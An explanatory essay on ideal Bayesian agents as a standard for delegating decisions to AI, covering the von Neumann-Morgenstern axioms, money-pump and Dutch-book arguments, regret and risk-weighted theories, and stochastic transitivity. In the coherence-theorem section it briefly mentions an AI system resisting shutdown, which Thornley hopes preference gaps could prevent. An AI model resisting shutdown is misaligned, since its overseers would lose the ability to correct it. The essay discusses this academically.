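# Ideal Bayesian agents as a standard for delegating decisions, and the gap from people and AI systems with cyclic or context-dependent preferences

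## What is an ideal Bayesian agent, and what is it a standard for?

The ideal Bayesian agent, or expected-utility agent, is the best-known model in decision theory, the study of how beliefs, preferences and choices fit together. The agent has a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability) in every possibility that matters to her choice, revises those credences by Bayes' rule when she gets new evidence, and always picks the option with the highest expected utility. No person fits this description exactly, and there is good reason to doubt that any AI system does. Philosophers and computer scientists still use the model, lately to work out when a person should let an AI system make a decision for her. How far their results apply to real people and AI systems depends on what kind of standard the ideal is.

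### States, acts and utilities

The model breaks a choice into states, which are the ways the world might be that the chooser cannot control, and acts, which are the things she can do. An act and a state together determine a consequence, and its utility is a number for how much she wants it. In Thoma's example in *Decision Theory*, the chooser can live on a boat in the Caribbean for a year or stay in her home town. She does not know whether the boat is seaworthy, and has a credence of 0.5 that it is.

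| | Boat seaworthy | Boat not seaworthy | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live on the boat | 200 | 20 | 110 |
| Stay in home town | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The last column comes from multiplying the utility of each consequence by the credence in its state and adding up:

$$EU(A) = \sum_j p(S_j)\, u(O_{A,j})$$

Here $p(S_j)$ is the credence in state $S_j$, and $u(O_{A,j})$ is the utility of the outcome of act $A$ in that state. For going to sea, the sum is 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 20 = 110, so an ideal agent with these credences and utilities goes to sea. She would stay at home if her credence that the boat is seaworthy fell below 4/9.

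Evidence can lower her credence that far. Suppose a surveyor inspects the hull, and he reports a fault in 80% of unseaworthy boats and, mistakenly, in 20% of sound ones. If he reports a fault, Bayes' rule lowers her credence that the boat is seaworthy from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2. Life on the boat is now worth only 56, so she stays.

Utility need not be proportional to money. Most people would take a million dollars over a coin toss for two million or nothing, although the average payout is the same, and that preference is rational on this model. The model also doesn't favour any particular ends, so an ideal agent can be generous or cruel. *Preferences and Utility*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, says that rationality imposes no conditions on what the utility function looks like.

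### The four axioms

The numbers 200, 100 and 20 look arbitrary. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to recover such numbers from a chooser's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is a set of consequences with known probabilities. Write $A \succeq B$ for "A is at least as good as B, by her lights", $A \sim B$ for indifference, and $pA + (1-p)B$ for a lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. Their four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) discusses one by one, are these (with independence in its two-way form):

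- Completeness: she can compare any two lotteries. For all A and B, $A \succeq B$ or $B \succeq A$.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C. If $A \succeq B$ and $B \succeq C$, then $A \succeq C$.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. If $A \succeq B \succeq C$, there is a p from 0 to 1 such that $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$.
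- Independence: mixing the same chance of some third thing into two options leaves the preference between them as it was. For every C and every p above 0, $A \succeq B$ if and only if $pA + (1-p)C \succeq pB + (1-p)C$.

Continuity tends to be the first axiom people object to, because it implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for ten dollars. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

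Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a chooser's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that she prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Decision theorists call this a representation theorem. Continuity makes it possible to measure utility. If Thoma's chooser is indifferent between staying at home and a lottery with a 4/9 chance of an undamaged year at sea and a 5/9 chance of a storm-damaged one, then home lies 4/9 of the way up the scale from the worse year to the better. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so any numbers with that spacing will do, such as 20, 100 and 200, or 0, 4/9 and 1.

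The result does not support the claim that one person wants something twice as much as another person does, because the zero and unit of each person's utility scale are arbitrary. It does give a precise sense in which two ideal agents can share values: they rank all lotteries the same way. The result also does not imply that an agent calculates anything, only that her preferences fit the formula. Thoma distinguishes realists, who think utility measures the strength of an actual desire, from constructivists, who think it is only a convenient way of writing preferences down. If a person's preferences break the axioms, a realist can still speak of her utilities, but for a constructivist she has no utility function to maximise.

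The theorem also does not show that anyone ought to obey the axioms. *Decision Theory, Philosophical Perspectives* describes arguments from representation theorems as the most compelling ones for maximising expected utility. But these arguments can persuade only someone who already finds the axioms compelling, and Thoma adds that the same preferences may have representations other than the expected-utility one.

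The probabilities are given in von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, but not in choices involving boats. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage showed how to derive credences from preferences too. If someone would rather stake a prize on rain tomorrow than stake the same prize on snow, she evidently thinks rain more likely, and Savage built a probability function from comparisons like this one. He treated an act as a function from states to consequences, and proved that anyone whose preferences over acts satisfy his axioms (completeness and transitivity again, a relative of independence, and some more technical conditions) behaves as if she maximised expected utility with exactly one set of credences. The proof requires her to have preferences over a very wide range of imaginary acts, including, as Thoma remarks, one that makes her very happy even if the apocalypse comes tomorrow. Updating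 by Bayes' rule is a further requirement, which governs how credences should change over time.

### Why a third option makes no difference

Two patterns of choice are impossible for an ideal agent. One is a set of cyclic preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Three numbers cannot each be larger than the next all the way round a circle. (The traditional complaint against such preferences is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the chooser, that leaves her with what she had and less money.)

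The other is context dependence, a change of choice between the same options when something irrelevant changes, such as their order, the wording or the presence of a third option. By the formula, a third option is irrelevant because the expected utility of living on the boat depends only on her credences and the consequences of living on the boat. Adding a cabin in the mountains to the menu therefore cannot make her pick home over the boat, whatever the cabin is worth. If it is worth 60, she still chooses the boat. If it is worth 130, she takes the cabin, but she still ranks the boat, at 110, above staying at home, at 100.

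This applies only if the new option gives her no new information. If the man selling the boat also offers salvage insurance at a surprisingly high price, his offer is evidence about the hull. She should update her credences, and changing her mind as a result is ordinary learning.

Someone accused of cyclic preferences may also redescribe the options, replying that "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" are different things, so there is no cycle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher John Broome answers that if the context affects how the chooser perceives the option, a full description should mention it, and if it does not, it should not affect the ranking. Thoma warns that unlimited redescription would make the axioms empty, since any behaviour could then pass as consistent. To limit redescription, Broome counts two outcomes as different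 only where it would not be irrational to prefer one to the other. Any charge of inconsistency, against a person or a language model, therefore depends on a judgement about which differences matter.

### Describing, judging and advising

Economists have long used expected utility descriptively, to predict behaviour, but it fails as an exact account of how people choose. In a problem that Maurice Allais devised in 1953, many people prefer a sure million dollars to a lottery with a 10% chance of 2.5 million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of 2.5 million to an 11% chance of one million. No utility function fits both choices, because the first requires that 0.11 × u(1 million) exceed 0.10 × u(2.5 million) + 0.01 × u(0), and the second requires the reverse. People's choices also depend on how the options are worded. Amos Tversky and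 Daniel Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people, and 72% of their subjects chose a programme that would save 200 for certain over a gamble that would save the same number on average. When the same programme was described as one under which 400 would die, 22% chose it.

None of this refutes the model as a criterion for how people ought to choose, just as accountants' mistakes don't cast doubt on arithmetic. In *The point of normative models in judgment and decision making* (2012), the psychologist Jonathan Baron says the main function of such models is to supply criteria that researchers can use to tell good judgments from bad and to test ways of improving them. The model also faces normative objections. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls expected utility the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists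 four major challenges to it: infinite value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities, and aversion to risk.

A good criterion need not be good advice, and the editorial *From Is to Ought* reserves the word "prescriptive" for models that specify how people can improve. Thoma illustrates the difference with people who are bad at working out expected utilities and do better with simple rules of thumb. Someone who always underrates storms after a fine week might do well never to sail without a survey, even though an ideal agent would sometimes skip it. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, the philosopher Daniel Villiger (2026) is less concerned about the gap between criterion and advice. He presents the calculation as a procedure people can follow (list an option's outcomes, value them, weight the values by likelihood, add them up, repeat for the other options, and pick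 the best) and holds that a choice can still be rational if it involves approximation and some mistaken beliefs.

### The question of delegation

Suppose the surveyor from the earlier example could make the choice himself. The person who decides whether to hand over a decision is the principal, and the person or AI system that may receive it is the agent. If the surveyor wants exactly what the principal wants, he sends her to sea when he finds no fault (expected utility 164, after updating) and keeps her at home when he finds one (100). Each happens half the time, so handing over the decision is worth 132 to her, compared with 110 for choosing now. But if he values her staying at home at 170, while she values it at 100, he keeps her at home whatever he finds. Handing over the decision is then worth only 100 to her, so she would do better to decide for herself.

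Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, study this trade-off in general, with AI systems in mind. (A version without the technical appendices, Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2026), is in the proceedings of the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI.) They observe that people already delegate to agents with somewhat different values, such as financial advisers who charge fees and doctors who give a case less thought than the patient would like. The principal should weigh the agent's accuracy, its values and its reach, meaning the decision problems and options it can access, and she is normally unsure about all three. According to one of their theorems, universal delegation, a willingness to hand over whichever problem from a rich class comes up, requires near-perfect alignment of values. Context-specific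 delegation, which covers one kind of problem or a known distribution of problems, can make sense with much less alignment.

Throughout, they assume that the principal and the agent are both ideal. They concede that this "rarely holds in practice", particularly for neural networks, which may have non-transitive preferences or behave differently in different contexts. They defend the assumption in two ways.

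One defence is that the ideal is a normative benchmark. People are not Bayesians, but knowing what optimal delegation looks like can still guide them. Herrmann and colleagues suggest treating the theoretical results as anchors, to be adjusted for cognitive limitations and for the case at hand. This is reasonable, since even a scatterbrained person deciding whether to defer to the surveyor benefits from asking how much more he knows than she does and whether he wants what she wants. But using the ideal as advice, and not only as a criterion, requires some way to tell how large the adjustment should be and in which direction.

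Herrmann and colleagues also defend the ideal by arguing that results about ideal agents set lower bounds on the difficulty of alignment. A lower bound here is a minimum requirement, not necessarily numerical, proved to hold even in a favourable case. They argue that if universal delegation requires near-perfect alignment even when the agent is rational and its beliefs and values are visible, delegating to an opaque system whose objectives nobody can read will be harder still. This assumes that an agent's departures from the ideal never lower the requirements for delegating to it. Herrmann and colleagues find this plausible, but their theorem does not establish it because it covers only expected-utility agents, and they leave the extension to non-Bayesian agents for future work.

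## Why think that a rational agent must satisfy the axioms?

The ideal agent can serve as a standard for delegation only if departing from the ideal is some kind of mistake. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives no reason to accept the axioms. The traditional argument for them is that someone who violates an axiom may pay for something she could have kept for free, just by acting on her own preferences. This argument is much stronger for some axioms than for others.

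### The money pump

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the earliest money pump in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In the version in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a university dean has three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000 a year, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, since in each case the higher rank costs her only $500. But she prefers C to A, because an extra $1,000 matters more to her than the difference in rank.

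Suppose she holds contract A and the dean charges a dollar for each swap. She pays to swap A for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has the contract she started with and 3 dollars less, and she has no reason in her preferences to refuse the same swaps again.

The cycle alone doesn't show that she is irrational. The argument also needs these premises:

- If she prefers one contract to another, there is some amount, perhaps tiny, that she would pay to swap.
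- Her preferences stay the same throughout, and they cover everything she cares about.
- At each offer, only the options still open to her bear on what it is rational to choose.
- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- If a set of preferences would force her into irrationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation.

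Because of the last premise, it doesn't matter that few people ever meet such a dean. Gustafsson thinks whether someone is rational shouldn't depend on whom she happens to meet. He also says he isn't trying to show that cyclic preferences have bad effects. So even if his argument succeeds, we can't use it to estimate how much a person with cyclic preferences will lose in practice.

### Looking ahead

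The candidate in the story treats each offer as though it were the last. This makes the argument weak, since losing money to someone who knows which offers are coming need not be irrational. Suppose the dean tells her about all three offers in advance. She should then pay a dollar to swap A for C, and stop there. She can predict that if she ever holds B, she will pay to return to A. Swapping C for B would therefore leave her with A and three dollars poorer than when she started, and she prefers to keep C. The dean hasn't exploited her, because she has paid for something she prefers to A and will keep.

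Decision theorists call this way of reasoning, from the last choice back to the first, backward induction. In 2000 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz published a pump that works against people who use it. In his version, the dean repeats any offer the candidate refuses, up to a total of three offers, and charges only for the return from B to A. The candidate can no longer stop at C, because the dean will offer B again and she will take it. When she holds C, she must therefore choose between ending with B and paying to end with A, and she prefers to pay. Refusing to leave A at the start would also lead to B in the end. So she trades A for C and C for B, then pays to return to A, even though she foresaw each trade.

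But this reasoning requires her to trust that she would choose sensibly even after making a choice that was irrational by her own standards, which Gustafsson concedes is implausible. He and Rabinowicz therefore designed a pump in which the dean asks for money at the outset. Each time she refuses an offer, the dean makes the next one, and the dealings end once she accepts. The table is easiest to read from the bottom.

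| Offer to the candidate, who holds A | If she accepts | If she refuses | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay $1 and be left alone | A, less $1 | She will end up with B | Accepts |
| Swap A for B | B | She will end up with C | Accepts |
| Swap A for C | C | A | Accepts |

She pays the dollar immediately, although she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers. Every choice that backward induction recommends here ends the dealings, so the argument no longer depends on her trusting herself to choose rationally after an irrational choice. If small, uniform changes in her wealth don't change her preferences, the dean can add more rounds until she pays over a million dollars to keep the contract she already had.

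The philosopher Arif Ahmed suggested in 2017 that a person with cyclic preferences can escape by regulating herself, which means avoiding, where possible, any option that may lead to a result she wouldn't pick from the full menu. She would never pick "A, less $1" from a menu that includes A, so she turns down the opening offer. Gustafsson replies with a case in which she holds a free lottery ticket that gives her A, B or C with equal chances. Whichever contract she draws, the dean will offer her the one she prefers to it for two dollars, and she will pay, so her ticket is in effect worth an equal chance of A, B or C, less two dollars. If the dean offers before the draw to leave her alone for one dollar, self-regulation doesn't require her to refuse, because she can't avoid getting something worse than the free ticket.

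### Sticking to a plan

A natural objection, raised in the forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, is that the candidate could look at the whole series of offers, choose a plan and carry it out. Philosophers call this resolute choice, and Edward McClennen defended it at length in 1990. A resolute candidate decides to refuse every offer, so she keeps A and pays nothing.

Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice and thinks none of them successfully defends cyclic preferences. Suppose the dean offers C to a candidate who holds A and has resolved to keep it. If she still prefers C, all things considered, she acts against her own preference by refusing. If adopting the plan has changed her preferences, she has given up the cycle, which is what the argument was meant to make her do. If the plan has left her unable to accept C, she had an extra option at the start,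 to bind herself, which the original problem doesn't include and which the dean could charge for. And if she wants to keep to the plan for its own sake, she is sticking to a decision after the reasons for it have gone, much as people do with sunk costs.

McClennen recognizes that the resolute candidate acts against her present preference, but he denies that a rational person must assess every choice without regard to her earlier plans. And a resolute candidate leaves the dean's office richer than one who has the same preferences and decides step by step. So the pumps show that it isn't safe to combine cyclic preferences with step-by-step choice, and one could in principle give up step-by-step choice. But this is an awkward way to defend a cycle. The resolute candidate has to pick a plan, and her preferences don't determine which, because for each of A, B and C there is another contract she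 prefers.

Another objection is that money-pump arguments would also count ordinary preferences as irrational. Suppose an exploiter offers an endless series of raises, on condition that anyone who accepts all of them must give the money back and pay a fee. Each raise looks worth taking, so ordinary preferences seem to lead to a loss. Gustafsson answers that rationality can't require accepting every raise, because someone who expected to accept them all would see that taking the first one leads to the fee, and would refuse it.

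### Dutch books

Frank Ramsey's argument about credences, published in 1931, has the same form. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by the chooser's own credences but together lose money whatever happens. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and a credence of 0.6 that it won't. She considers $6 a fair price for a bet that pays $10 if it rains, and for one that pays $10 if it doesn't. If a bookmaker sells her both, she pays $12 and gets back $10 whether or not it rains.

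| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on rain, bought for $6 | +$4 | −$6 |
| Bet on no rain, bought for $6 | −$6 | +$4 |
| Total | −$2 | −$2 |

If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker would buy the bets from her, paying $8 for the pair and collecting $10. She avoids a sure loss only if the two credences add up to 1. If her credences obey the laws of probability, no finite set of such bets guarantees her a loss. In 1973, Paul Teller published a related argument for Bayes' rule, which he credited to David Lewis. According to the argument, anyone who plans to revise her credences in a different way will accept a series of bets, some before and some after the evidence arrives, that together guarantee a loss.

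The argument assumes that small sums matter to her in proportion to their size, that buying one bet doesn't change what she will pay for another, and that she will buy or sell any given bet at the same price. The last assumption is the most doubtful. In Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 problem, an urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather get $100 if the ball is red than if it is black, but would also rather get $100 if it is black or yellow than if it is red or yellow. No single credence in black fits both choices, since the first requires it to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3. Such a person may have no exact credence in black. If she buys bets on black only at very low prices and sells them only at very high ones, the bookmaker can't be sure of making money from her.

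### Regret, pain and cycles

Some philosophers and economists think that certain violations are perfectly reasonable. Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and independently David Bell, proposed regret theory in 1982. On this theory, people compare what they get with what they would have got from the option they turned down. If $a_j$ and $b_j$ are the values of A's and B's consequences in state $j$, considered on their own, a person prefers A to B when

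$$\sum_j p_j\, Q(a_j - b_j) > 0$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of state $j$, and $Q(-x) = -Q(x)$. If $Q(x) = x$, this is ordinary expected utility. Someone who minds regret gives large differences more than proportional weight, for instance by squaring their size and keeping the sign. Take three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
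| C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

Option A is worse than B by 1 in two states and better by 2 in the other. The sum is (−1 − 1 + 4)/3, which is positive, so she prefers A. By the same arithmetic, she prefers B to C and C to A. Loomes and Sugden concluded that rationality doesn't require transitivity, because anticipating regret isn't irrational.

A defender of expected utility can reply that if regret matters, it belongs in the description of the outcome. "Getting 1 and having missed 3" is then a different outcome from "getting 1 and having missed 2", and the cycle disappears. If regret isn't worth including, it is hard to see why the agent should pay to exchange one of these options for another, since all three give the same chances of the same prizes. Loomes and Sugden argued in 1987 that a person avoids money pumps if she refuses to pay for anything she would regret having turned down for free. Gustafsson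 objects that the free option is already gone by the time she is asked to pay, and that she should regret her earlier mistake of turning it down.

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels reject transitivity more radically, arguing that "better than" itself isn't transitive. One example is a series of possible pains. The first is a year of torture, the second is two years of very slightly milder pain, the third is four years of pain slightly milder again, and so on, until the last is a barely noticeable ache that lasts for an immense time. Each step seems to make things worse, since the pain lasts twice as long and is almost as bad. Yet many people think the ache is better than the torture. Temkin's explanation is that different considerations matter in different comparisons, so duration matters a great deal between neighbours in the series but very little between torture and a mild ache.

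The Mere-Addition Paradox in population ethics is a similar case of cyclic preferences. In world A, everyone has a very good life. World B has far more people, but their lives are barely worth living. World C has the same people as B, but those who were in A have very good lives, while the added people have lives still just worth living, though slightly worse than the lives in B. Many people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. They prefer C to A because the added people have lives worth living and nobody is worse off.

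John Broome replies that transitivity is part of the meaning of any comparative, so "better than" can't be cyclic, just as "taller than" can't. Others say that one of the steps must be wrong, and that people are bad at imagining very long periods of time. I doubt that an appeal to meaning can settle the matter, since Temkin can say that "better than" then doesn't refer to the relation he cares about. The money pump applies to anyone whose preferences follow these judgments, but it doesn't settle the matter either, because it concerns what one can rationally prefer, not what is good.

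### Options that resist comparison

Completeness requires a person to be able to compare any two options. Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between caring for his mother and fighting for his country, might reasonably have preferred neither without finding them equally good. If he were indifferent, an extra ten dollars for enlisting would make him prefer to enlist. If he still had no preference after the offer, he would have what philosophers call a preferential gap.

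A gap can be costly. Suppose someone has a gap between an apple and an orange, and a dime makes no difference to it. She swaps her apple for an orange, and then swaps the orange for an apple and pays a dime. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but together they cost her a dime for nothing. She can avoid this by being cautious and refusing the swap for the orange, so Gustafsson builds a longer pump against cautious people. She holds the apple, and the exploiter makes four offers in turn, leaving as soon as she accepts one:

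- keep the apple and pay 10 cents;
- keep the apple and pay 20 cents;
- swap the apple for the orange;
- swap the apple for the orange and pay 10 cents.

She might accept the last offer, because she has a gap between the apple and the slightly more expensive orange. She should therefore be cautious and take the orange while it is free. But she also has a gap between the free orange and the apple at 20 cents, so she might accept the 20-cent offer too. Refusing to pay 10 cents at the start could cost her 20 cents and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the apple at 10 cents, so she pays 10 cents for an apple she already had.

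In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a policy for people and machines with gaps in their preferences, which is never to choose an option they like less than one they have already turned down. Someone who follows it refuses to pay 10 cents and must then refuse to pay 20. If she turns down the free orange, she must also turn down the one that costs money. She ends up with the apple or the orange, pays nothing, and never acts against a preference. This makes the policy much easier to defend than the resolve of a person with cyclic preferences, who has to refuse something she wants more.

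Gustafsson considers a similar policy, which Rabinowicz described in 1995, and objects that it gives no reason to refuse the more expensive orange once the free one is gone. The objection may be right, but the policy can work even if it isn't compulsory. If she knows that she always follows it, she can predict that refusing the opening offer will cost her nothing.

### The Allais choices and risk

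The Allais choices challenge the independence axiom. In Gustafsson's version, the larger prize is $5 million, and the gambles can be pictured as a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 2 | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| Lottery 3 | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| Lottery 4 | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

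People commonly choose lotteries 1 and 4. Within each pair, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery one picks, so by independence they shouldn't affect the choice. Without those tickets, the two pairs are identical.

Lara Buchak defended these preferences in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). She thinks that beliefs and desires leave open how much weight a person should give to the worse and the better possibilities. Order the outcomes from worst to best, $x_1$ to $x_n$, with probabilities $p_1$ to $p_n$. The risk-weighted expected utility of a gamble is

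$$REU = u(x_1) + \sum_{i=2}^{n} r\!\left(\sum_{j=i}^{n} p_j\right)\left[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\right]$$

A person starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement in utility, weighted by $r(p)$, where $p$ is the probability of getting at least that much. The function $r$ never decreases, with $r(0) = 0$ and $r(1) = 1$. If $r(p) = p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, the person is averse to risk, and a coin toss between utilities of 0 and 100 is worth 25 to her instead of 50.

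Let the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. With $r(p) = p^2$, lottery 1 is worth 1 and lottery 2 is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. Lottery 3 is worth 0.11² = 0.0121, and lottery 4 is worth 2 × 0.1² = 0.02. These are the Allais preferences. An expected-utility agent with the same utilities would choose lottery 2, at 1.09, over lottery 1. (Risk weighting also has consequences for delegation, since some risk-weighted principals refuse an expert's help.)

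Gustafsson also constructs a money pump for the Allais preferences. Suppose a person holds a gamble in which a fair coin gives her lottery 2 or lottery 3. After the toss, an exploiter will offer to replace lottery 2 with lottery 1, or lottery 3 with lottery 4, for two dollars. She will accept either offer. So if she does nothing now, she faces a coin toss between lotteries 1 and 4, less two dollars. But that toss gives a 5% chance of $5 million, a 50% chance of $1 million and a 45% chance of nothing, the same chances as her original gamble. She will therefore pay a dollar before the toss to avoid the offer. Gustafsson extends the argument to the Ellsberg preferences, which have the same structure.

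Buchak can't avoid this by denying that the cheaper deal is better, because her theory never favours a gamble that is worse at every level of probability. She replies that the plan of refusing every offer isn't available before the toss, since the person can't make her later self carry it out. Gustafsson answers that only the person's own preferences prevent her from doing so. The disagreement is again about whether a rational person must choose step by step, but the view that she need not is more attractive here. A person averse to risk can say exactly which plan she thinks best, which someone with cyclic preferences can't do, and she has an intelligible reason to stick to it.

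### Must a capable AI system maximise expected utility?

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems would tend to become expected-utility maximisers, because any other way of choosing wastes resources. In his example, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose will waste time taking taxis in a circle between the three cities. Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in an explanatory article for a general audience, Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*.

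One of Yudkowsky's examples involves no cycle of stated preferences. Alice has 8 apples and an orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples. She ends with 5 apples and an orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. No consistent rate of exchange between apples and oranges would explain all her trades. Similarly, if a hospital administrator wants to save as many lives as possible on a fixed budget, his spending must be consistent with some price per life (leaving aside projects too large for the budget). Otherwise, he could save more people by moving money between projects. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent that doesn't waste what it wants must act as if it had consistent utilities.

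Arbital notes that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve. But people wouldn't be able to spot the remaining mistakes of a much more capable system, so it might still look to them like an expected-utility agent.

Thornley replies in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that the theorems cited in this debate don't prove what people cite them for. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, for example, doesn't prove that an agent violating the axioms will choose a strategy that is worse by its own preferences, and an agent with gaps in its preferences can avoid such strategies by following Thornley's policy. This matters to him because he hopes that such gaps could help keep an AI system from resisting shutdown.

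Losses won't necessarily push a system towards complete preferences. If the system can foresee the trades on offer, it can avoid the losses without filling the gaps in its preferences. If it can't, it may never learn that it missed anything, and so has no reason of its own to change. A stronger worry is that the training process or the designer might fill the gaps for it. Whether that happens depends on which trades are common in training, so we can't determine it from a theorem about rational choice.

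Adam Bales (2023) reconstructs the argument from exploitation in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* and concludes that it fails, though he thinks the way it fails helps show how to model advanced AI. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, go further and call expected utility theory "both unnecessary and insufficient for rational agency". They think it is unnecessary because agents can avoid exploitation without following it, and insufficient because it doesn't specify which preferences are acceptable or how reasons shape them. They suggest building tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a task but don't fit a single utility function across tasks.

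Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think expected utility is only weakly informative about what an AI system will do. If utilities can attach to entire histories of the world, some utility function fits any behaviour, including riding taxis in circles all day. The coherence argument therefore makes predictions only if we assume that the system cares about particular things, such as money, time or apples, and trades them often. It gives good reason to expect such systems to show fewer blatant cycles as they become more capable, but much less reason to expect them to lose the gaps in their preferences or their aversion to risk. How exploitable current language models are is a separate question, which researchers have begun to measure.

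### The case axiom by axiom

The ban on cycles of strict preference, which is only part of transitivity, has the strongest support. Gustafsson's argument for it has six premises and doesn't assume any of the other axioms. The main way around the argument is to make a plan and keep to it even against one's preferences, but a person with cyclic preferences has no best plan to keep.

The case for full transitivity is weaker. It also rules out the preferences of someone who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two in her coffee, or between two and three, but who prefers three to one. She is indifferent between adjacent amounts, so she has no cycle of strict preferences. To construct such a cycle, Gustafsson has to assume either that any small disadvantage breaks a tie or that a gamble is preferable if it is at least as good in every event and better in some. Both assumptions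 are plausible, but he also relies on completeness.

Completeness has the weakest support of the three axioms for which he claims a proper money pump. The argument for it needs ten premises, and an agent can avoid the pump without choosing anything it disprefers. This weakens the case for the others, because his arguments for full transitivity and for the version of independence that expected utility requires both assume completeness. The argument for a weaker form of independence, which forbids only outright reversals of preference, does not assume completeness. That argument is serious, although anyone who finds Buchak's account of risk convincing has a principled reason to resist it.

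Gustafsson acknowledges that there is no true money pump for continuity. Someone who violates it can end up paying a fixed sum for an arbitrarily small change in the odds, which looks foolish but isn't a certain loss. For example, a person who cares above all about reducing the chance of the worst outcome, and considers the next worst only to break ties, violates continuity but is safe from any sure loss. The Dutch book argument is a good reason for anyone with exact credences to follow the laws of probability, but a much weaker reason for everyone to have exact credences.

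Some requirements of the ideal-agent benchmark for delegation are therefore much easier to defend than others. The requirement that preferences not be cyclic is difficult to reject. But an agent with gaps in its preferences, or with an aversion to risk that expected utility can't capture, may be rational in a way that Herrmann and colleagues' theorems don't cover.

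## Do people have cyclic preferences, or only inconsistent moments?

The ban on cyclic preferences is the part of the ideal that is hardest to reject, so it matters whether ordinary people break it. This is hard to test because people don't choose the same way every time. Someone who faces the same two gambles twenty times, with other questions in between, may well take one twelve times and the other eight. If she picks a over b, b over c and then c over a, her preferences may be cyclic, or she may have misread a question or changed her mind before the last one. Someone who tossed a coin for every choice would complete a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible patterns of three choices are cycles.

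Researchers give people the same choices many times and count how often they pick each option. To infer anything about preferences from these frequencies, researchers need a theory of why choices vary.

### Error or a change of ranking

Write $p(ab)$ for the probability that a person picks a when she has to choose between a and b. The single-scale noise model gives each option one fixed score, $u$, and attributes all the variation to random error:

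$$p(ab) = F\big(u(a) - u(b)\big)$$

Here $F$ is a rising curve that equals 1/2 when the scores are equal. If $F$ is the logistic curve and a, b and c have scores of 3, 2 and 1, she picks a over b 73% of the time, b over c 73%, and a over c 88%.

People who fit this model satisfy weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if $p(ab)$ and $p(bc)$ are both at least 1/2, then so is $p(ac)$. They also satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that in that case $p(ac)$ be at least as large as the larger of $p(ab)$ and $p(bc)$. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, treated the weak condition as the natural meaning of transitivity for people whose choices vary. He defined someone as preferring a to b if she picks a over b more than half the time.

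In a ranking mixture, the person instead follows one of several transitive rankings, drawn at random each time she chooses, and $p(ab)$ is the total probability of the rankings that put a above b. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) illustrates this with a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice of two places to meet. Offered each pair 30 times, she picks the alumni centre (a) over the library (b) 20 times, the library over the coffee shop (c) 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She is just picking the place nearer to the room where she teaches that day, though her choices seem irrational.

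| Day | Nearest | Next | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | a | b | c |
| Wednesday | b | c | a |
| Friday | c | a | b |

Suppose a person ranks three options in the order a, b, c on Mondays, b, c, a on Wednesdays, and c, a, b on Fridays. If she is equally likely to choose on each of these days, she prefers a to b with probability 2/3, and likewise b to c and c to a. Her majority choices form a cycle, although none of her rankings does. Three voters with these rankings would produce the same cycle by majority vote, the paradox that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785.

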